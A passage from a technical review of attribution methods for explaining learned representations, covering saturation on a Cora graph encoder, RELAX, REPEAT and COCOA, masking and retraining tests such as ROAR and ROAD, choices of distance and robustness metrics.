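A small made-up example shows that saturation can happen on graphs. Suppose a paper's representation is the average of its own value and those of the papers linked to it. If its own value is 0 and the three linked papers each have a value of 4, its representation is 12/4 = 3. Cutting one link gives 8/3 = 2.67, cutting two gives 2, and cutting all three gives 0. The total shifts from the original value are 0.33, 1 and 3, so each cut has a larger effect than the one before.

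If the links are treated as numbers that can vary between 0 and 1, the slope of the representation for each link is 4/(1 + 3)² = 0.25. Summing the slopes over the three links gives a predicted fall of 0.75, but the actual fall is 3. The two differ because averaging makes each link matter less when there are many others. They would still differ if links could have any strength, so the discrete values are not the cause.

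Integrated gradients should cope well with this kind of saturation. Along the line from no links to full links, it gives each of the three a score of 1, and these add up to the correct total of 3. If saturation were the main problem on Cora, integrated gradients should have beaten saliency and probably come first. It did not come first, which counts against saturation as the explanation, or at least suggests that something else also went wrong.

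Discrete links could also cause trouble because integrated gradients computes its averages by running the encoder on graphs in which every link has, for example, half its normal strength. No such graph occurs in training, so the slopes there may have little to do with the effect of removing a link completely. Dimmed digits are also slightly unusual inputs for an MNIST encoder, but real digits do contain grey pixels.

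How the team adapted the test to graphs may matter too. The attribution tools they used explain one output at a time, such as the class of one paper, so the team needed a workaround to explain the representation of the whole graph. The tools also give each paper a single score, although cutting a paper off removes all its links at once. In the averaging example, cutting three links has nine times the effect of cutting one, so scores that treat the links as separate could seriously underestimate the effect.

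A third possibility is that random masking is hard to beat on this graph. The average paper in Cora has only about four links. Cutting off any linked paper changes its representation and usually those of its neighbours, so even a random choice nearly always has some effect. On MNIST, a randomly chosen pixel is often already black, so masking it changes nothing.

One encoder on one graph, tested with an improvised ranking procedure, is too little evidence for Pariza and colleagues' general conclusion that attribution methods fail to explain graphs well. For Cora, a direct test is feasible. The encoder has only about 47,000 parameters, so it could easily run 2,708 more times, with a different paper cut off each time, to measure how much each paper changes the representation. If a ranking based on those measurements clearly beat the random control, the problem would be the attribution scores.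 If it barely did, the papers would matter too equally for this test to distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

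## Methods that compare representations by similarity: RELAX, REPEAT and COCOA

Removing one feature at a time is feasible for the papers in Cora but impractical for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, because it would take 50,176 runs and removing a single pixel would usually hardly change the representation. Wickstrøm and colleagues proposed RELAX to explain representations. It hides large random parts of the image at once and works out each pixel's influence from many such trials. REPEAT runs RELAX several times to check how stable its results are. COCOA compares the image with a chosen set of other images instead of with itself.

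### How RELAX scores a pixel

RELAX has five steps:

1. Encode the original image and store f(x).
2. Fill a grid of 7 by 7 cells with random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random position. This gives a mask m with soft edges and values between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, so that the hidden areas fade to zero, and encode the result.
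4. Compute the cosine similarity s between the new representation and f(x). It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 3,000 masks and average the similarities for each pixel, giving more weight to masks that keep more of that pixel.

The importance of pixel i is

b_i = E[s(f(x), f(m ⊙ x)) · m_i] ≈ (1/N) Σₙ sₙ · m_i(n),

where N is the number of masks, sₙ is the similarity for mask n and m_i(n) is that mask's value at pixel i. A pixel scores highly if the representation tends to stay close to the original when the pixel is visible.

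With this formula, a pixel can also get a higher importance score just because the random masks happened to keep it more often. The version Wickstrøm and colleagues used in their experiments avoids this by dividing by the sum of the mask values, Σₙ m_i(n), instead of N. It also updates the importance and the uncertainty together after each mask, so it needs no second round of encoding.

The three-feature encoder from earlier, with the representation (2, 1, 1), has eight masks if each feature is either kept or set to zero. The four masks that keep x₁ give similarities of 1, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.82, which average 0.91. The four that keep x₂ give 1, 0.91, 0.58 and 0.41, which average 0.72, and x₃ gets the same score. RELAX therefore ranks x₁ first, as integrated gradients did.

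These scores have no natural zero. If the encoder had a fourth input that it ignored, that input would still score 0.63, the average similarity over all eight masks (counting the empty image as 0). The scores also don't satisfy completeness, so their total has no particular meaning, but neither property affects the ranking.

Cosine similarity detects some changes that the auxiliary function misses. In an earlier example, masking moved a representation from (3, 4) to (−1, 7), which left the inner product at 25 but lowered the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.71. But if masking doubled the length of the representation without changing its direction, the cosine similarity would stay at 1 despite a large latent shift.

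### Uncertainty and the number of masks

RELAX also gives each pixel an uncertainty, which is the weighted variance of the similarities around the pixel's score:

u_i = Σₙ (sₙ − b_i)² · m_i(n) / Σₙ m_i(n).

In the example, the uncertainty is 0.004 for x₁ and 0.058 for x₂. The calculation covers every possible mask, so both scores are exact and the uncertainty does not come from sampling error. The uncertainty is larger for x₂ because the effect of keeping x₂ depends on whether x₁ is visible.

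The paper's printed formulas for importance and uncertainty both divide by N. Taken literally, they would give uncertainties of 0.106 for x₁ and 0.095 for x₂, which reverses the order. Each importance score would be only about half the typical similarity, and the gap between them would add to the uncertainty.

A variant called U-RELAX sets a pixel's score to zero if its uncertainty is above a threshold. The main experiments set this threshold to the image's median uncertainty, which removes about half the pixels.

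Wickstrøm and colleagues also derive how many masks are enough. If the similarities lie between 0 and 1, the error in a pixel's score is below t with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

RELAX states that 3,000 masks keep the error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. But its formula requires about 26,500 masks for that, and 3,000 masks guarantee only an error below 0.03 at the same probability. This bound applies to each pixel separately, and it rises to about 0.05 for all 50,176 pixels together.

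An error of 0.03 would be serious, because RELAX scores differ very little within an image. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2025) plots scores for one photograph that range only from about 0.79 to 0.81, so the bound can't guarantee a correct ranking. Actual errors seem to be well below the bound, as Wickstrøm and colleagues found when they compared scores with a reference computed from far more masks. They attribute this to the bound's assumption that similarities can fall to 0, which almost never happens because some of the image always remains visible.

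### How RELAX compares with gradient methods

The main experiments use three ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet. One learned from labels, one is SimCLR, and one is SwAV, which learns by assigning different views of a picture to the same cluster. Wickstrøm and colleagues took 1,000 images from each dataset and ran every test three times. On PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two collections of photographs with outlined objects, they measured how well the maps matched the outlines. The simplest of these scores, the "pointing game", is the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring pixel falls on an object. The results on PASCAL VOC were:

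| Method | Supervised | SimCLR | SwAV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RELAX | 86.6 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| Averaged gradient | 82.8 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.9 | 73.3 | 75.8 |
| GradCAM | 78.7 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 59.1 | 48.2 | 51.5 |

RELAX also came first on MS COCO and on two other measures of overlap with the outlines. But all the gradient methods here explain the average of the coordinates, which is a weak target because it depends on arbitrary axes. The preprint version, *REPEAT* (2024), includes a fairer comparison in its appendices, where the gradient methods use the auxiliary function. With a supervised ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC, guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, ties with RELAX at 0.86 on a localisation score. Integrated gradients scores 0.67 and saliency 0.62. With a vision transformer, RELAX scores 0.85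 and the best gradient method only 0.55.

Matching the outlines is evidence of plausibility. On monotonicity, the faithfulness score based on AlexNet's class probabilities, RELAX scored 20.2 for SimCLR and 21.3 for SwAV, against 18.6 and 18.5 for GradCAM. On the supervised encoder, GradCAM scored higher, with 19.6 against 18.3. U-RELAX raised RELAX's scores to 23.6 for the supervised encoder and 22.9 for SimCLR but lowered the score for SwAV to 18.3. With VGG13 in place of AlexNet, RELAX scored higher than GradCAM on all three encoders, and U-RELAX improved the score only for the supervised one. The maps and encoders were the same, so the differences between the AlexNet and VGG13 results come from the classifier used for scoring.

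In the user study, 13 people each chose one of six maps for each of ten images. Of the 130 votes, 79 went to RELAX, 29 to U-RELAX, 21 to three gradient methods combined and 1 to random noise. The options did not include integrated gradients or GradCAM. Some participants said they preferred maps that covered whole objects to maps that traced edges. This preference favors RELAX because its masks consist of soft patches about 32 pixels wide, which make its maps smooth regardless of the encoder. Participants were told to pick the map that best matched how *they* would explain the important content of the image, so the study measured plausibility.

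The similarity measure affected the results much more than the replacement for hidden pixels. Filling the hidden areas with random noise instead of zeros changed the localisation scores by at most three points. In a smaller experiment on 100 images, replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance cut SimCLR's pointing score on PASCAL VOC from 88.7 to 34.7. Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that the direction of a representation matters more than its length. But distance increases as two vectors become less similar, so if they put it into the formula without changing its sign, the map would rank pixels in reverse. That could explain much of the drop, so the result is weak evidence against measuring latent shift by distance.

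### REPEAT: is the pixel certainly important?

Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues argue that RELAX measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. Suppose a pixel counts as important if its score is above 2. One pixel scores 5.6 ± 0.1 and another 5.6 ± 1.2. The second score is less precise, but both pixels are clearly important.

REPEAT treats each pixel as a variable that is either important or unimportant. It runs RELAX ten times, with new masks each time. In each run, a pixel counts as important if its score is at least the average score in that run's map. If p is the probability that the pixel counts as important, its uncertainty is p(1 − p). A pixel that counts as important in all ten runs or in none has an uncertainty of 0. The uncertainty is 0.09 if the pixel counts as important in nine runs, and it peaks at 0.25 if it does so in five.

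To preserve a ranking among the important pixels, REPEAT doesn't simply count the runs. It estimates p as

p̄_i = (1/K) Σₖ I_i(k) · b_i(k) / max_j b_j(k),

where K is the number of runs and I_i(k) is 1 if pixel i counted as important in run k and 0 otherwise. This weighting mixes the size of the score with its certainty. If a pixel had half the maximum score in every run and was always above the threshold, p̄ would be 0.5 and its uncertainty would be the highest possible, even though every run agreed. RELAX largely avoids this problem because its scores are so close together. In the photograph with scores from 0.79 to 0.81, every weight is at least 0.97. Other base methods could have wider ranges of scores.

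A pixel is "certain" here if drawing new masks would not move it across the threshold. With enough masks, every run would give nearly the same map and almost all the uncertainty would disappear, even if the map were wrong. The threshold is relative, so some pixels count as important in any image whose scores vary.

Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues use fewer masks, about 1,000 per run, to save time and make the runs more varied. They justify this with a new bound based on the similarities they observed, which ranged from 0.5 to 0.84. They say the bound requires 1,258 masks for an error of 0.035 with a probability of 0.95, but the printed formula gives 512. The formula also does not account for masks that hide the pixel, which can make the averaged quantity, similarity times mask value, zero. With the full range from 0 to 0.84, the standard inequality requires about 1,060 masks, so their final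 choice is still reasonable.

Their largest claimed gain is in detecting unfamiliar images. They applied REPEAT to photographs from PASCAL VOC or MS COCO and to satellite images from EuroSAT, and tested whether the satellite images had higher uncertainty. They report an AUROC, which is 1 if the uncertainties separate the two groups perfectly in the expected direction, 0.5 if they do no better than chance, and 0 if they separate them perfectly in the *opposite* direction. For PASCAL VOC, the results were:

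| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---:|---:|
| REPEAT | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Saliency | 0.797 | 0.002 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.782 | 0.001 |
| RELAX | 0.000 | 0.000 |

RELAX's uncertainty separates the two groups perfectly, but it is lower for satellite images, so someone who knew this in advance could reverse the rule and get a perfect score. REPEAT's advantage is that its uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar data, as expected, but this does not always hold. *REPEAT* reports a second test with small pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST, where the AUROC is 0.999 for ResNet-50 but 0.001 for the vision transformer. The paper suggests this is because the pictures are mostly black background, which the method confidently marks as unimportant. High uncertainty is therefore not a dependable sign of unfamiliar data unless it has been tested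 on the kind of data in question.

REPEAT also produces more concise uncertainty maps. Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues measure conciseness by entropy, which is low when a few pixels hold most of the uncertainty. With ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC, RELAX scores 10.82, the maximum for an image of this size, so its uncertainty is spread almost evenly over all the pixels. Guided backpropagation scores 10.41 and REPEAT 9.97. A map that spread its uncertainty evenly over about 43% of the image would also score 9.97.

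They also replaced the encoder's trained weights with random ones to check whether the uncertainty maps became more spread out, as they should if the maps depend on what the encoder has learned. On PASCAL VOC, the relative increase in spread was 0.48 for REPEAT with ResNet-50 and 0.13 with the vision transformer. It was negative for every other method.

None of this shows that REPEAT ranks pixels better than RELAX. The two methods have identical localisation scores on both encoders and both datasets, and REPEAT's importance scores are less robust (0.22 against RELAX's 0.01, where lower is better). The encoders in these experiments also learned from ImageNet labels, so results could differ for encoders trained without labels.

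### COCOA: what makes this input like those?

RELAX and the auxiliary function both compare an image with itself. Lin, Chen, Kim and Lee, in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, point out that this limits what a user can ask. Their method, COCOA, compares the image with a chosen set of examples, the corpus, and contrasts it with a second set, the foil. The number it explains is

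γ(x̃) = (average of s(x̃, c) over the corpus) − (average of s(x̃, v) over the foil),

where s is again the cosine similarity between the representations of the two inputs.

A made-up encoder with one coordinate for dogs and one for cats gives a photograph of a dog and a cat the representation (3, 4). Hiding the dog changes this to (0, 4), and hiding the cat changes it to (3, 0). The auxiliary function falls from 25 to 16 without the dog and to 9 without the cat, so both animals matter and the cat matters more. If the corpus is dog pictures with representations along (1, 0), and the foil is cat pictures with representations along (0, 1), the contrast γ starts at −0.2. It drops to −1 without the dog and rises to 1 without the cat. The dog now gets positive scores and the cat negative ones, because the scores explain what makes the picture like dogs and unlike cats rather than what produced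 its representation.

Lin and colleagues show that γ equals the inner product of the image's representation, scaled to length one, with a fixed vector that points from the average of the foil towards the average of the corpus. Any attribution method that can explain a single output can therefore explain γ. These methods include integrated gradients and RISE, which explains classifiers by random masking and is the basis of RELAX.

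The contrast can solve two problems with the auxiliary function. For an encoder that scales its output to length one, label-free saliency is zero everywhere, but similarity to a corpus usually still has useful slopes. If γ uses plain inner products instead of cosine similarity, adding a constant vector to every representation changes γ only by a constant, so the slopes stay the same and the ranking from integrated gradients no longer depends on where the origin of the latent space lies. Cosine similarity, which Lin and colleagues use for their main results, does not have this second benefit.

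In their evaluation, they used 100 corpus images per class and 1,500 random training images as the foil. They measured insertion and deletion by the probability a classifier gave the corpus class. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10, this was a linear classifier on top of the encoder. For MURA, a set of bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, it was the network's own last layer. The table shows the area under the insertion curve (higher is better), then the area under the deletion curve (lower is better), for images from the same class as the corpus.

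| Attribution method and target | ImageNet, SimCLR | CIFAR-10, SimSiam | MURA, supervised ResNet-18 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Integrated gradients, label-free | 0.362 / 0.136 | 0.403 / 0.249 | 0.631 / 0.513 |
| Integrated gradients, COCOA | 0.422 / 0.119 | 0.386 / 0.230 | 0.807 / 0.330 |
| Gradient SHAP, label-free | 0.409 / 0.131 | 0.500 / 0.244 | 0.691 / 0.523 |
| Gradient SHAP, COCOA | 0.445 / 0.123 | 0.508 / 0.211 | 0.788 / 0.419 |
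| RISE, label-free (RELAX) | 0.396 / 0.160 | 0.630 / 0.283 | 0.704 / 0.600 |
| RISE, COCOA | 0.456 / 0.126 | 0.663 / 0.256 | 0.840 / 0.415 |
| Random | 0.269 / 0.268 | 0.329 / 0.329 | 0.624 / 0.629 |

SimSiam learns by matching the representations of two altered copies of an image, without pushing those of other images away. The label-free rows use cosine similarity to the image itself. COCOA does better in every pair except insertion on CIFAR-10 with integrated gradients. The gap is largest on MURA, perhaps because normal and abnormal X-rays look alike and only a small part of the representation separates them. Much of the gain there comes from the foil, since insertion with integrated gradients reaches only 0.653 with a corpus but no foil.

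These tests favour COCOA because they measure movement towards the corpus's class, while the label-free methods explain the whole representation, much of which may have nothing to do with that class. The mismatch is clearest for images from a different class, where the insertion scores with RISE on CIFAR-10 are 0.107 for COCOA, 0.070 for random masking and 0.039 for the label-free target. A label-free map can score worse than random masking even when it is faithful. If the corpus consists of cats, a label-free map of a dog picture will highlight the dog, and inserting those pixels first lowers the classifier's probability for "cat".

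### Does a corpus bring labels back?

In their experiments, Lin and colleagues drew each corpus from a labelled class, so labels determined what the maps explained. Using COCOA this way is close to explaining a linear probe, except that COCOA gets its direction by subtracting one average from another instead of by training. This takes far fewer labels, since a single corpus image can give good results and more than about 20 make little difference. It also works for classes whose labels were not used to train the encoder. Because the averages completely determine the direction, COCOA avoids the arbitrary shifts in a probe's weights that changed the maps in Gairola and colleagues' experiments.

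The corpus and foil can also be chosen without labels. Lin and colleagues used an original photograph as the corpus for altered copies of itself, and random images as the foil. For a picture of an English springer spaniel, the maps highlighted the dog's face in the original and in the cropped, flipped and recoloured copies. When the researchers rotated the picture by 90 degrees, the classifier labelled it a llama and the map highlighted the dog's body instead.

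In COCOA's experiments with CLIP, a caption such as "This is a photo of a" followed by a chosen word replaced the corpus. For a picture with a bicycle and a car, the map highlighted either one, depending on the word. The caption names the object to look for, even though it isn't a class label from a dataset, and CLIP learned to connect words with images from captions that people had written.

Another option uses the image itself in place of the corpus and subtracts its similarity to random images. This uses no labels and helps somewhat. With integrated gradients on MURA, it raised insertion from 0.631 to 0.690 and lowered deletion from 0.513 to 0.453, but it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

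COCOA returns a map for any corpus, even if the encoder has learned nothing about what the examples have in common. Lin and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and suggest developing a separate check that the representation contains the relevant information.

### Cost and access to gradients

| Method | Encoder runs per image | Gradients needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 2, one with a backward pass | Yes |
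| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 51, of which 50 with a backward pass | Yes |
| RELAX | About 3,000 | No |
| REPEAT | About 10,000 | No |
| COCOA | Same as the underlying method, plus about 1,600 once for the corpus and foil | Only if the underlying method needs them |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one, so RELAX needs about 20 times as much computation as integrated gradients with 50 points. The difference hardly matters for one X-ray, but it would for a million images.

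RELAX works with any system that takes an image and returns a vector, including a commercial service whose weights are secret. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied it to HOG, an older hand-designed method that describes an image by the directions of its edges. For a photograph of a cat on a staircase, the HOG map emphasised a cord running along the stairs, while the maps for SimCLR and SwAV centred on the cat. Methods that don't use gradients also avoid problems such as saturation at the input, but they depend more on how the encoder responds to partly hidden images.

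### When the method and the test both use masks

RELAX and the masking test both hide pixels, run the encoder again and compare the result with f(x). In the extreme case, a method could mask each feature separately and rank the features by the latent shift. No other method could score higher on the masking test at M = 1, because the test repeats the measurement that produced the ranking. The ranking would be correct for that baseline, but passing the test would add no evidence.

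RELAX overlaps with the test only partly, because it hides large soft-edged areas instead of a few top-ranked pixels and measures cosine similarity instead of distance. COCOA compares gradient methods with random masking (RISE) on the same target, which gives some idea of how much the overlap helps. With the label-free target, RISE has the worst deletion score on all three datasets. On ImageNet it gets 0.160, against 0.136 for integrated gradients and 0.131 for Gradient SHAP. On insertion, it comes first on CIFAR-10 and MURA and second on ImageNet.

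This is probably because RISE scores each pixel using images with large parts missing. Insertion also starts with most of the image hidden, so both favour pixels that are informative when little else is visible. Deletion starts with nearly the whole image visible, which is rare under RISE's random masks. Like deletion, the standard masking test removes the top-ranked pixels first, so these results suggest that it does not automatically favour RELAX over gradient methods. They are not conclusive, because Lin and colleagues measured class probabilities instead of latent shifts.

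A comparison of the two families can reduce the overlap by using one replacement, such as zeros, to compute the RELAX scores and another, such as a blurred copy, to run the masking test. If RELAX's lead disappeared, it probably came from using the same replacement in both. The same precaution applies to integrated gradients, which also uses a baseline, because the original experiments used the same baseline for the method and the test.

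## When a larger shift does not show a better ranking

A ranking can beat the random control without reflecting what the encoder depends on. This happens most easily on MNIST, where masking a pixel means setting it to black and most pixels are already black.

### Random masks mostly miss the digit

Graham (2014), in *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks*, counts 150 non-zero pixels in the average MNIST image, or 19% of the 784. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) turns every pixel fully black or fully white and reports a matching figure of 0.813, evidently the share of background pixels.

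Suppose an image has 784 pixels, of which 150 are not black, and the test masks M = 50 pixels by setting them to black. The random control masks 9.6 non-black pixels on average, and masking the other 40 or so changes nothing because they are already black. A ranking that picks only non-black pixels changes all 50. To change as many on average, the random control would have to mask 261 pixels, a third of the image.

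The size of the latent shift depends on how the changes combine. If each changed pixel moves the representation by the same amount and at right angles to the others, the shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so changing 50 pixels moves the representation about 2.3 times as far as changing 9.6. If the movements are all in the same direction, it moves 5.2 times as far. Under these assumptions, a random ordering of the non-black pixels, made without running the encoder, could beat the control by a factor of 2.3 to 5.2.

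Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP get this advantage automatically, because both multiply by x_i − x̄_i, which is zero for every black pixel. DeepLIFT also gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline. As long as at least 50 pixels have positive scores, none of these methods masks a pixel that is already black.

Unlike integrated gradients, saliency does not multiply its scores by x_i − x̄_i, so it can give high scores to the empty space around a stroke. Masking those pixels changes nothing, so the test counts them as mistakes. If 20 of saliency's top 50 pixels are black, masking all 50 changes only 30, while masking the top 50 for integrated gradients changes 50. Some of the lead that Crabbé and van der Schaar found for integrated gradients on MNIST may therefore come from this multiplication rather than from averaging gradients. Multiplying the saliency scores by the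 same factor and rerunning the test would help check this.

Saliency also beat the random control on MNIST, which is better evidence because the method never uses the baseline. But even that result may not show a better ranking. MNIST digits are scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred, so the border is almost always black. A map that simply favoured the middle of every image would place about 19 of its 50 masks on ink, twice as many as the control.

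One can reply that blackening a black pixel really does have no effect, so a correct ranking for this baseline should put such pixels last. That's true, but anyone can work it out from the image and the baseline alone. A fairer control would have the same information:

- **Random choice among changed pixels.** The control picks M pixels at random from those that differ from the baseline. A method that beats it has found out which parts of the ink matter more.
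- **Ranking by |x − x̄|.** This masks the pixels that change most. The absolute integrated gradients score is |x_i − x̄_i| times the absolute average slope, so any advantage over this control must come from the slopes, which are the only part that depends on the encoder.
- **An edge detector.** This gives the same map for every encoder, trained or untrained. A method that can't beat it may only be drawing outlines.

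On CIFAR-10, the last two are nearly the same, since subtracting a blurred copy from a photograph leaves mostly edges. The replications have already given conflicting results about whether all the methods beat random masking on CIFAR-10, so its encoder would be a good one to try them on.

### Unfamiliar images and retraining

A masked image may also move the representation because it looks unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in a classifier in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but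 the original network could not use it.

Their answer was ROAR, the test that Crabbé and van der Schaar later adapted for an autoencoder:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

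A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of estimating importance on three collections of photographs, with a random ranking and a Sobel edge filter as controls. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy maps, did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages such maps, did worse than a single map.

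Integrated gradients also did poorly in a smaller ROAR test on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), even though, as the paper notes, the method satisfies completeness. Yet it comes first in the masking test for encoders. The results may differ because its top pixels are often scattered, and a retrained network can learn to estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours.

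One of the examples meant to support ROAR also shows a problem with it. Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, leaving those four until last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until the 12 uninformative features had been removed. They concluded that the test without retraining was misleading.

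But all 16 features also contained a shared source of noise, about ten times as strong as the signal. A model fitted to these data should use the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate that noise and subtract it. Removing them would hurt the original model because it depends on them, so the test without retraining may have given the correct result for that model. ROAR measures what a new network can do with the remaining data, so it does not test faithfulness to a particular encoder, although it is a good way to check whether unfamiliar images are distorting the result.

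*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports a second problem: the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, the test removes it, and the retrained network learns to use the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the map gets a bad score even though it correctly marked the object.

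They express this with mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a tells us about b. If C is the class, m the mask and x′ the image after removal, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | m) + I(C; m) − I(C; m | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second if the altered image hides the mask well. If every removed pixel gets a special value, the altered image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and does not cancel any of the second.

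Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills in the masked pixels using their neighbours and a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. The rankings of attribution methods then agreed much more closely, whether the most relevant or the least relevant pixels were masked first. Rong and colleagues also found that with the pixels filled in this way, skipping the retraining made no significant difference and saved up to 99% of the computation.

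*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAD, like ROAR, gives blurry maps better scores. Blurring a map can't add information about the model, so any improvement in score from blurring comes from something else. This bias would probably also improve RELAX's scores, because its maps are smooth.

### What retraining would mean without labels

ROAR relies on accuracy, which an encoder trained without labels doesn't have. Crabbé and van der Schaar used the loss of a new autoencoder instead, but they don't specify whether the autoencoder had to reconstruct the altered digit or the complete one. This matters a lot because an altered digit becomes easier to reconstruct as more of it is removed, and an all-black image is trivial to reconstruct.

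One also cannot evaluate a ranking by retraining the encoder and measuring how far the representations have moved. The new latent space may be a rotated or stretched version of the old one, so the distance between an old representation and a new one means very little.

A closer equivalent would train a new network to predict the original representation, f(x), from the masked image, and compare its error for each ranking with its error for the controls. The errors are comparable because the target stays fixed, and the new network is trained on masked images. A large error would mean that the removed pixels held information about the representation that the remaining pixels could not replace. The mask could still leak information about f(x), since the choice of pixels depends on it.

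Filling gaps as in ROAD and then running the ordinary masking test would take less computation, but this suits photographs better than digits. Filling a small gap in a digit's stroke from the neighbouring pixels more or less redraws the stroke, so the representation would hardly change until a whole stretch of the stroke had been removed.

The original test's random control should cancel some of the effect of unfamiliar images, because its own images are unfamiliar too. But it may not cancel all of it, because an encoder's training data may be much closer to images with scattered dots than to images missing a piece of a stroke.

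### When training teaches the encoder to ignore the mask

The noise added to MNIST digits in training probably weakens the random control for the denoising autoencoder. The inpainting autoencoder is a clearer case, because its training images each had about 157 randomly blanked pixels. Masking 50 random pixels corrupts an image less than training did, so the control's curve should stay low at first, regardless of the ranking's quality. Choosing the control's pixels in connected patches would make the comparison fairer.

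Contrastive encoders cause a related problem because they learn to ignore the alterations used in training. SimCLR's standard recipe for large photographs, for example, includes random blurring. If an encoder has learned to ignore blur, replacing any set of pixels with blurred copies will shift the representation very little. The curves for all the rankings will then lie near zero, and which one is highest will depend on small chance differences. Colour changes are also common in training, and they would similarly weaken a test that replaces colours but leaves shapes intact.

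Training on random crops also makes the encoder less sensitive to missing regions. Suppose it can recognise a dog from either the head or the body. Masking the head alone might then shift the representation less than masking a patch of grass that appears in nearly every crop, even though the encoder uses the head.

A small shift under blur shows that the encoder doesn't need the fine detail that blurring removes, but it doesn't show that the ranking is bad or that the pixel is unimportant under every replacement. If one ranking wins with a black, a grey and a blurred baseline, the choice of baseline probably doesn't explain the win. If the winner changes, each result holds only for its own baseline. The MNIST experiments by Pariza and colleagues can't show whether the baseline determines the winner, because they changed the mask as well.

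### The choice of distance

The standard test uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance and RELAX uses cosine similarity, and the two measures can rank the same features in opposite orders. Suppose an image has the representation (3, 4). Masking feature A doubles it to (6, 8), and masking feature B changes it to (4, 3). Feature A matters more by Euclidean distance, because masking it shifts the representation by 5, compared with 1.41 for B. By cosine similarity, masking A has no effect, while masking B lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.96.

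Whether to measure a shift by Euclidean distance or by change in direction alone depends on what the representation is used for. An autoencoder's decoder uses both the length and the direction of the representation, so Euclidean distance makes sense for the MNIST and heartbeat encoders. For the CIFAR-10 encoder, a large Euclidean shift could be mostly a change in length, which SimCLR's training loss and many image searches ignore. If every representation has length one, the choice doesn't matter.

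A few coordinates with a wide spread can also dominate the distance. Suppose an encoder has 100 coordinates, and across images one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 99 have a standard deviation of 1. The wide coordinate accounts for about half of the average squared distance between two images. If masking feature A moves the wide coordinate by 5, and masking feature B moves 16 of the others by 1 each, the shifts are 5 and 4, so A ranks higher. If each coordinate is first divided by its standard deviation, the shifts are 0.5 and 4, so B ranks higher.

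The masking test is unlikely to detect this problem. The auxiliary function gives more weight to large coordinates, and coordinates with a wide spread are often large. The method therefore ranks pixels that affect the wide coordinate higher, which raises its score on the test.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would help, but the result would depend on the axes. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this by also accounting for correlations between coordinates:

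d(u, v) = √((u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. It stays the same if we rotate the latent space, stretch it or move its origin. Its drawback is that it magnifies directions in which the representations barely vary, and those may contain only noise. Since the test already computes every representation, trying all three distances would cost almost nothing.

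### Stability under small changes

The masking test uses one map per image, so it can't detect a method whose map changes completely when the image barely changes. Robustness metrics test for this, usually by measuring how much the map changes after small changes to the input. But the model itself may react strongly to a small change, in which case the map should change.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, therefore count two inputs as similar only if the model's outputs are also close. For a classifier with the logit F_y for the predicted class y, x̃ is similar to x if

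|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ρ.

Their metric, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the attribution map of x and the maps of such inputs, so lower is better. The second condition matters less in practice, because they generate the similar inputs with a small generative network, trained separately for each image on about 1,500 copies of it. Plain random noise worked badly because the model misclassified about half of the altered images with noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with 0.06.

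In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, OSR ranked eight attribution methods in the same order for a well-trained classifier as for a badly trained one. An older sensitivity metric did not. On CIFAR-10, it ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained classifier (83.9% accuracy) and fourth for the badly trained one (56.9%).

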